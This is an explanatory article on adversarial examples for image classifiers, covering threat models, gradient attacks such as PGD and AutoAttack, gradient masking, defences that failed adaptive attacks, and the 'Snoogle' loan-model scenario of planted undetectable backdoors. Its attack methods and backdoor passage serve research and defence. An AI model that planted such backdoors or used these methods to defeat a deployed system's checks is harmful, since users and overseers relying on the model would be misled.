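# Adversarial examples, the cost of robustness in accuracy, and what undetectable backdoors imply

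## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it is within a small, stated distance of one the classifier gets right. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image recognition, where the difference between the two inputs can be too slight for a person to notice.

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs used to test image classifiers. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck, with 10,000 images reserved for testing. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower each number in a picture of a frog by at most 8, so that a value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. People would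 still see a frog, but an ordinary network may label the picture a truck. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers, includes an ordinarily trained network that labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly without an attack and 0.0% when an attacker can make changes of this size.

Researchers usually divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and write the limit in this example as 8/255. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon).

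The other common dataset in this field is ImageNet, which is far larger and has full-resolution photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it contains 14,197,122 labelled images. Most experiments use the 1,000-class subset from the annual competition, usually with a budget of 4/255.

### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier takes the list of numbers x, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights θ, which training adjusts. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. It is close to zero when the correct class scores far above the others, and large when a wrong class does.

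The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that can vary. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases slightly. Training uses the slopes for the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes for the input's 3,072 values to decide which to raise and which to lower so that the loss increases.

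### Norms and threat models

A norm condenses a change to an input, written δ, into a single length. Two norms dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any one value. If three values change by 3, −4 and 0 steps of 1/255, the ℓ∞ length is 4/255.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the same three changes it is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 steps, or 5/255.

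An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by that amount, which gives a total ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The customary ℓ2 limit for the same images is 0.5, less than a third of that. But an attacker can use the whole 0.5 to move a single value across half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit doesn't allow. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so a network that resists one may still fail against the other.

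A threat model states which changes the attacker may make, how large those changes may be, and what the attacker knows. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) separates the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability in much this way. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained model, while one with limited knowledge has to train a substitute on similar data and attack that. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, assumes an attacker who knows the model fully. This is the cautious choice, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails when the secret leaks.

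A robustness figure has no meaning without its threat model, and the leaderboard's threat models are now widely used in the field. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) drew on 186 robust models from the leaderboard: 98 for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, 20 for CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 0.5, 38 for CIFAR-100 (a related dataset with 100 classes) at ℓ∞ 8/255, and 30 for ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255.

### Standard risk and robust risk

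The standard risk of a classifier is its expected loss on an input x and label y drawn at random from the data distribution D:

$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y)\,\big]$$

For robustness, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker act before the classifier does. If S is the set of allowed changes, the robust risk is

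$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big]$$

The maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker picks the worst allowed change separately for each randomly drawn input. If the loss is one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one, standard risk is the error rate and robust risk is the share of inputs that the attacker can make the classifier get wrong. Robust risk is never below standard risk, because the attacker is always allowed to leave the input unchanged.

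Random test data estimate the standard risk accurately. With 10,000 independent test images and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate doesn't require knowing how the classifier works or trusting whoever trained it, as long as the test images come from the distribution on which the classifier will be used.

The same procedure fails for robust risk, because each test image contributes the maximum loss over all its allowed variants instead of a single observable loss. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image lies at least 8 steps from either end of the scale, each value can take 17 settings, so the image has 17 to the power 3,072 variants, a number with about 3,780 digits. Adding test images does not help with this, because each new image has its own maximum to compute.

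Trying random variants of an input does not help much in finding adversarial examples either. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared random noise with deliberately chosen changes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For one small network, chosen changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. Even at size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits. A user who sees the same answer after small random changes therefore learns something about the network's average behaviour near that input, but almost nothing about its worst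 case.

### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice, researchers use two kinds of estimate instead, one that can be too high and one that can be too low.

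Robust accuracy, as papers report it, is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still treats as the standard tool. A successful attack produces an adversarial example, which proves that the model fails on that input. But a better attack might succeed on inputs where the stated attack failed, so the reported figure is an upper estimate of true robustness.

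Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is also a certificate, a proof that no allowed change alters the answer. Provided the certifier is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input with an adversarial example inside the radius, this figure is a lower bound. An input without a certificate may be perfectly stable, with the proof method too weak to show it. For the same test inputs and the same threat model, then:

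certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

Four entries from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255 show how differently this can turn out.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the best known attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% at most |
| Top-ranked entry | 93.68% | 73.71% | none listed |
| MeanSparse, ranked second | 93.60% | 73.10% | none listed |
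| Small network trained to allow proofs | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The two bounds for the small network in the last row put its true robust accuracy within an interval of 0.4 points, or forty test images in ten thousand, though the network misclassifies more than half of the unmodified images. The top-ranked entry has only an upper bound. Croce and colleagues leave certified figures out of their ranking on the grounds that they often fall far below the true robust accuracy, while attacks typically come much closer. Experience with published defences makes that judgement reasonable, but it does not prove that the attack figure is close for any given network.

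The MeanSparse row shows how an upper estimate can mislead. The network's robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, which would rank it first. An attack better suited to its design lowered this to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. Bunzel still lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

Robust accuracy also depends on the size of the budget, ε. It equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, therefore recommend plotting performance against attack strength. They sketch curves for two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate without an attack becomes the less accurate one as the attack gets stronger.

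A model can be stable without being accurate. A classifier that labels every image "frog" has no adversarial examples near any frog, at any budget, but its clean, robust and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 are all exactly 10%. A less extreme case of too much stability is the invariance-based adversarial example, an input that has been changed substantially but gets almost the same response from the model. For example, someone might add a bar across the top of a handwritten 1 so that every reader sees a 7, and the model might still answer 1. Ordinary adversarial examples instead exploit a model's excessive sensitivity.

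Croce and colleagues want the budget ε to be small enough that no allowed change alters the true label. If ε is too large, some allowed changes turn the object into something else, and a classifier then scores as more robust for keeping a label that is now wrong. The customary budgets are based on a judgement about what people see in such images, and no theorem guarantees that they are small enough.

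### Origins in spam filtering

Biggio and Roli trace research on adversarial examples to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each word. They showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message's wording could get it past such a filter and still leave it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and adding harmless ones.

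Biggio and colleagues extended such attacks in 2013 to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, by following the gradient of the classifier's score. Their main test was the detection of malicious PDF files. At the end of the same year, Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in work on image recognition. They produced one for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied. On AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255. People expected attacks on spam filters, but few had expected a network with excellent test results to fail on a picture indistinguishable from one it had just recognised. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a small, well-crafted change to a natural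 input that leads to a wrong output.

### Where a norm fits badly

Norms are mathematically convenient but match human judgement only roughly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many values by far more than 8/255, yet the viewer sees the same scene. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and they point to work on rotations, colour shifts and other changes closer to human perception.

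*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes a different complaint, that perturbations of 8/255 are unrealistically strong. Even simple detectors flagged the altered images almost perfectly, and results on small images did not carry over to larger ones. These findings are more relevant to how much damage an attacker could do to a system that screens its inputs than to the classifier itself. A real attacker would also try to evade the detector, which AutoAttack is not designed to do.

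A small change is harder to define outside images. Biggio and colleagues argued that the distance measure should reflect the attacker's effort, which depends on the application. For spam, they suggested counting the words changed. An attacker cannot feasibly remove content from a PDF file, and adding content may change several measured features at once. Text has no agreed measure of a small change. Replacing "now" with "not" in "the payment is now due" changes one letter and reverses the meaning, whereas a complete rewording may preserve it. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives the discreteness of text as one reason why the framework built for images does not transfer directly to language models. The precise results on robustness therefore mostly concern inputs that are lists of numbers.

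### A model trained by someone else

A loan application is mostly such a list. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans based on an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy itself by running it on past applications it has held back and counting the errors. Even a dishonest supplier would find it hard to cheat on this test.

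A backdoor is a hidden property of a model that lets the holder of a secret key change the model's output on any input by slightly changing that input. With a backdoor in a bank's loan classifier, Snoogle could sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which last digits of the requested amount to change so that the classifier approves the loan.

Such altered applications would almost never appear among the bank's test cases, so the model would still pass the accuracy check. To rule them out, the bank needs to know the model's worst behavior on inputs close to each application, and the supplier may have planted that behavior deliberately. What a user can learn about the robustness of a model that someone else trained depends on whether the user can inspect the weights or only submit inputs and read the answers, and on how much computation the user has available.

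## How adversarial examples are found and defences tested

Random changes to an image rarely produce an adversarial example, so an attacker who knows the network follows the gradient of the loss instead.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, begin with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If the attacker adds a change δ to the input x, the score becomes

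$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$$

The attacker controls only the last term, w·δ. To raise the score as much as an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows, the attacker changes every input value by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If there are n input values and the weights have average size m, the score rises by εmn. The rise is therefore proportional to n, even though ε stays the same.

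A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker can change each value by up to 8/255, choosing the signs so that every change moves the score in the same direction shifts it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, the individual contributions are just as large but mostly cancel. The typical size of their total grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. If the image scored 0.5 above the threshold between two classes, the chosen signs would change the answer, while random signs would do so only if their total landed almost 30 standard deviations from its average.

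A neural network isn't linear, but within a small enough region its loss is close to linear, with the gradient in the role of the weights. The same reasoning then gives the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack needs only one gradient computation. For a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, it finds exactly the worst change within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise such a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget is large, but people can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. A non-linear network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

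### Projected gradient descent

The gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss further away. Projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
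3. Project the result back into the allowed region. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this means returning any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the answer.

With Π for the projection and S for the set of allowed changes, one step is

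$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Consider a pixel value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. The value may start at 125 and rise to 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128, the highest value allowed. (The method's name refers to descent because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.)

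Attacks that take more steps can find adversarial examples that a one-step attack misses. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly and 56.1% after the one-step attack at 8/255. Seven steps of projected gradient descent lowered its accuracy to 50.0%, and twenty steps lowered it to 45.8%. The one-step and seven-step results therefore overestimated the network's robustness by at least ten and four percentage points, respectively.

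Mądry and colleagues also tested how much the attack's result depends on its starting point, by running it from 100,000 random starts for several images. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained in this way, but much less well for other defences.

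### Smallest changes, queries and transfer

Projected gradient descent looks for the largest loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change, while Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes their attack as maximising L(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖, where λ sets the penalty on distance, and searching for the λ that gives the smallest successful change. Carlini and Wagner also used a different loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, so increasing it moves the input directly towards misclassification.

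Some attacks only submit inputs and observe the answers. If the classifier reveals its scores, the attacker can compare them at nearby inputs to estimate the gradient, or make random changes and keep those that help. If it reveals only the label, the attacker can start from an image the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the original as long as the answer stays wrong. Tramèr and colleagues note that even label-only attacks can match gradient-based ones if they run long enough.

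Adversarial examples crafted on one network often work against another, which is called transfer, but they work less well than a direct attack. Seven steps of projected gradient descent cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 50.0% when the attacker used that network's weights, and to 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy. Examples made on an ordinarily trained copy barely affected the network, leaving 86.0% accuracy. Two networks with the same architecture can work very differently inside if they are trained from different random starts. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

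### Why a failed attack proves little

When an attack finds nothing, either the input has no adversarial example within the budget or the search missed one, and the score is the same in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues give an example in their study of Ensemble Diversity, a defence that trains several networks together to rank the wrong classes differently. Its developers had reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, but they had used only ten steps of projected gradient descent, each a tenth of the budget.

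Tripling the step size reduced the accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it fell to 20%, and with 250 steps to 10%. More steps had no effect, so the attack appeared to have converged. But running it three times on each image reduced the accuracy to 7%, and a different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original, eventually reduced it to 0%. Someone who had stopped when the first attack appeared to converge would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

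### Gradient masking

A defence can also make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a network first rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Its output then changes only in jumps, and the gradient between them is zero. Projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, although a slightly larger change might still cross a jump and alter the answer.

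Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three forms of it that defences build in, and give a remedy for each:

- Some defences include an operation with no usable slope, such as rounding. The attacker runs the network unchanged but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient.
- Others add randomness, so that a single gradient is unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
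- In others, a long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were all claimed to be robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers devised new attacks that defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the threat models the defences' developers had chosen. The other two defences involved training the network on adversarial examples, and the researchers could not refute the claims made for them.

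They also list five warning signs of masking:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack
- an attack that uses only queries does better than one with the full weights
- an attack with no limit on the change fails on some images
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none
- a larger budget doesn't increase the attacker's success

Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound, although Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs are not a conclusive test.

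A better test is an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one that the attacker designs after the defence is completely specified, knowing how it works and restricted only by the threat model. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included some adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected, mostly with well-known techniques. Often the developers had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence.

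The table gives examples from both studies. The budget is about 8/255 in every row except that for Ensemble Diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy under the adaptive attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
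| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Some defences in the table kept some robust accuracy under attack, but that doesn't necessarily mean the defence itself helped. Mixup Inference blends each input with other images before classifying it. The underlying network had 42.5% robust accuracy without the blending, so little of the apparent gain remained. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, reduced robustness. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, adversarial training gave 47% robust accuracy alone and 30% when combined with the encoding,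 probably because the masked gradients also weakened the attack used in training.

Asymmetrical adversarial training is the most instructive case, because its developers had tested it carefully. They used a separate detector for each class and designed an adaptive attack for the whole system. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to survive, but then noticed that the attack's loss could increase without bringing the classifier closer to a mistake, for example if all the detectors' scores rose equally. They fixed this by targeting each wrong class in turn. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences.

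### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If every defence needs its own expert attack, comparing a hundred of them is hardly feasible. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that works without tuning. It consists of four attacks:

- The first is a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point found so far. It maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
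- The second uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class.
- The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy has a weakness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change which class wins, but it pushes the probability of the winning class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein avoid this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

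$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \ne y} s_j \;-\; s_y}{s_{(1)} \;-\; s_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the correct class's score, s_y. The denominator is the highest score minus the third-highest. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. AutoAttack uses a version of this formula adapted to a chosen wrong class.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models with no random component. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One CIFAR-10 network, whose developers had reported 31.4%, kept 89.48% accuracy under AutoAttack's first attack and 0% under its second. Testing with several different kinds of search is therefore much safer than running one for longer. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and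 colleagues, AutoAttack gave 44.04%, only three points below the reported figure.

RobustBench turned this procedure into a common standard, and Bunzel describes it as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. It fixes the datasets and budgets, and its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted scores. Croce and colleagues also exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because standard attacks tend to fail on these even when they are not robust. They say they will relax these restrictions if reliable standard tests for such models become available.

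AutoAttack alone is not enough to test a defence, as k-Winners-Take-All shows. This defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is almost useless. The developers reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for one adversarially trained network, and AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, worked much better than the other three attacks in AutoAttack. Restarting it 30 times instead of once lowered the accuracy to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variants at each step and reduced the accuracy of a network with the same defence to 0.16%.

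AutoAttack now issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. RobustBench also accepts results from outside researchers' adaptive attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

### Recent evidence on the tests themselves

Defences still score well in early evaluations and then fail in later ones. A prominent recent case is diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to remove noise from each image before classification and is meant to remove the attacker's changes with it. According to Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier evaluations had computed the gradients through the generative model incorrectly and had sampled too few of its random outcomes. When both errors were corrected, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority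 vote over several purified copies. A second group independently confirmed the finding.

Some problems affect even models that satisfy RobustBench's restrictions. Talluri cites Li and colleagues' finding that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain training settings. He also reports that an attack by Guo and colleagues outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. AutoAttack's figures can still be useful, since a better attack may lower them only slightly, but they can be too high even on models that it was designed to test.

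Talluri's own software is meant to automate more of the process. It combines more than 50 attacks with a quick check for gradient masking. In his experiments, 92% of the configurations that the check flagged had masked gradients, but this figure doesn't show how many masked models the check misses, which matters more to someone relying on it. The software also includes a score that ranks models much as AutoAttack does and is about 30 times faster to compute. The rank correlation was at least 0.81, which means that the two methods put roughly nine out of ten pairs of models in the same order. The score is useful for deciding which models to test first, but any error in AutoAttack's ranking carries over to it.

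In the same experiments, worst-case robustness was 23.5 points below average robustness when the attacker could choose among several kinds of change. A high score under one norm is therefore weak evidence that a system is robust to attackers who can use another.

Language models might eventually take over designing adaptive attacks. Talluri reports that Carlini and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking AI agents to break defences on their own. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in real research code, while a stronger language model succeeded on 54% and 21% respectively. These results predate the much more capable agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

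When an attack's loss levels off, that search has stopped making progress, but a different search may still succeed. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step attacks on small networks trained to recognise pictures of clothing, using 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The loss levelled off before the last step, but the average loss curves and the consistency of the gradient's direction from step to step looked similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of steps before the first wrong answer separated the networks more clearly. The study covers only one small architecture, but Croce and Hein had seen a related problem on larger models, where ordinary projected gradient descent often levelled off at a lower loss than their improved version reached.

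*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the field's history as a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. Adversarial training has held up against these attacks better than most other methods, and repeated failures to break it are evidence in its favour. But this evidence is limited to the attacks people have tried, so its strength depends on the effort and ingenuity behind them.

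The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is known to misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, either unmodified or after an attack. No attack tried so far has succeeded on the other 7,371, but any of them may still have an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size. Attack testing can therefore give an upper estimate of robustness, but it cannot show that adversarial examples are absent.

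The bank with a loan classifier from Snoogle is in a harder position than these researchers, who could read how each defence worked and design an attack against it. The bank may not know what its supplier has built into the model.

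## Why trained networks have adversarial examples

Gradient attacks succeed against almost every ordinarily trained image classifier, but researchers still disagree about the cause. Better training could remove adversarial examples if they come from a flaw in training, but not if the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes them unavoidable for every classifier.

### Linearity

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the pockets of wrong answers around each image arise because networks are too irregular. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks behave too much like linear models. Designers prefer nearly linear components because they make training easier. But in a linear model, thousands of tiny changes can all push the score in the same direction.

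This explanation accounts for the success of the one-step attack, which treats the loss as linear. It also implies that inputs with more dimensions are easier to attack and that less linear models resist attacks better, but neither implication has held up well.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score of an unmodified image also grows with the number of pixels, so the attacker's relative advantage need not grow. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size, both with an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, an attacker needed an ℓ2 change of 4.6 at the small size and about 31 at the large one. Spread evenly over the image, both changes come to about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images had fifty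 times as many dimensions.

Some linear models have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the left half. Moving an image towards the other class turned its right half grey, so a person would find it ambiguous too.

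A linear classifier's vulnerability to small changes in its input depends on how its weights w align with the data. The distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that a small change to x is enough to change the classifier's output when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. The changed input is an adversarial example only if its true label stays the same, which can easily happen when the classifier's boundary is at a large angle to the true one.

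Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to tilted decision boundaries. Suppose one coordinate, x₁, is about +1 for one class and −1 for the other, while a second coordinate, x₂, carries no information about the class and hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁ has a boundary at a distance of 1 from the centre of each class. The sign of x₁ + 100x₂ works just as well on real data, because 100x₂ is rarely larger than 0.3, but its boundary is only about 0.01 from each centre, and an attacker can cross it by changing x₂. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt, so they regarded the strongest adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting.

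Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation. Most image classifiers are built from units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, which makes the network exactly linear within each of many small regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed where a straight line through the input space crosses from one region to the next. They found that networks were less linear in the direction of an attack than in random directions, which contradicts the explanation's main assumption. Networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making robustness provable, were also much more linear than ordinary ones, although Goodfellow and colleagues had expected robustness to require less linearity. Linearity helps explain why following the gradient works well for finding adversarial examples, but not why the decision boundary is so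 close.

### Concentration of measure

In some high-dimensional distributions, most points are close to the boundary of any classifier. Gilmer et al. argued this in 2018 for points on two concentric spheres. Shafahi et al. and Mahloujifar et al. soon extended the argument to other distributions.

The simplest case is an input x with d independent coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its length is about √d, or 55 if d is 3,072 as in a CIFAR-10 image. Let A be any set of inputs with probability one half, such as all those that a two-class classifier assigns to its first class, and let A_t be the set of points within distance t of A. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, among all sets of equal probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the smallest neighbourhood. The half-space x₁ ≤ 0 has probability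 one half, and its t-neighbourhood is x₁ ≤ t. The probability of this neighbourhood is Φ(t), the chance that a standard normal variable is at most t. For every A, therefore,

$$P(A_t) \ge \Phi(t)$$

Applying this to both classes shows that at least a fraction 2Φ(t) − 1 of inputs are within distance t of the boundary. That is 68% for t = 1 and 95% for t = 2, in any number of dimensions. A typical input in d dimensions has length √d, so the change needed to cross the boundary shrinks relative to the input's length as d grows. At 3,072 dimensions, a change of less than 4% of that length is enough for 95% of inputs.

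Crossing the boundary produces an adversarial example only if the true label stays the same, so the inequality is more useful when applied to the classifier's errors. If the errors have probability Φ(a), at least Φ(a + t) of all inputs are within t of an error. With an error rate of 1%, a is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error and at least 99% are within 4.65.

Distances scale differently on the Boolean cube, where an input is a string of d bits and the Hamming distance counts the positions in which two strings differ. Suppose each bit is a fair coin toss and the classifier labels inputs by whether more than half the bits are ones. The number of ones has a standard deviation of √d/2, so an attacker typically has to flip about that many bits, or 28 if d is 3,072. Harper's theorem shows that no other set of probability one half has a smaller neighbourhood, so P(A_t)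 is at least about Φ(2t/√d). Reaching most inputs therefore takes t of order √d, whereas a constant was enough in the Gaussian case. The two results agree relative to the size of the space, because √d flips are about 1/√d of the d bits, and a constant step is about 1/√d of a typical Gaussian input's length, √d.

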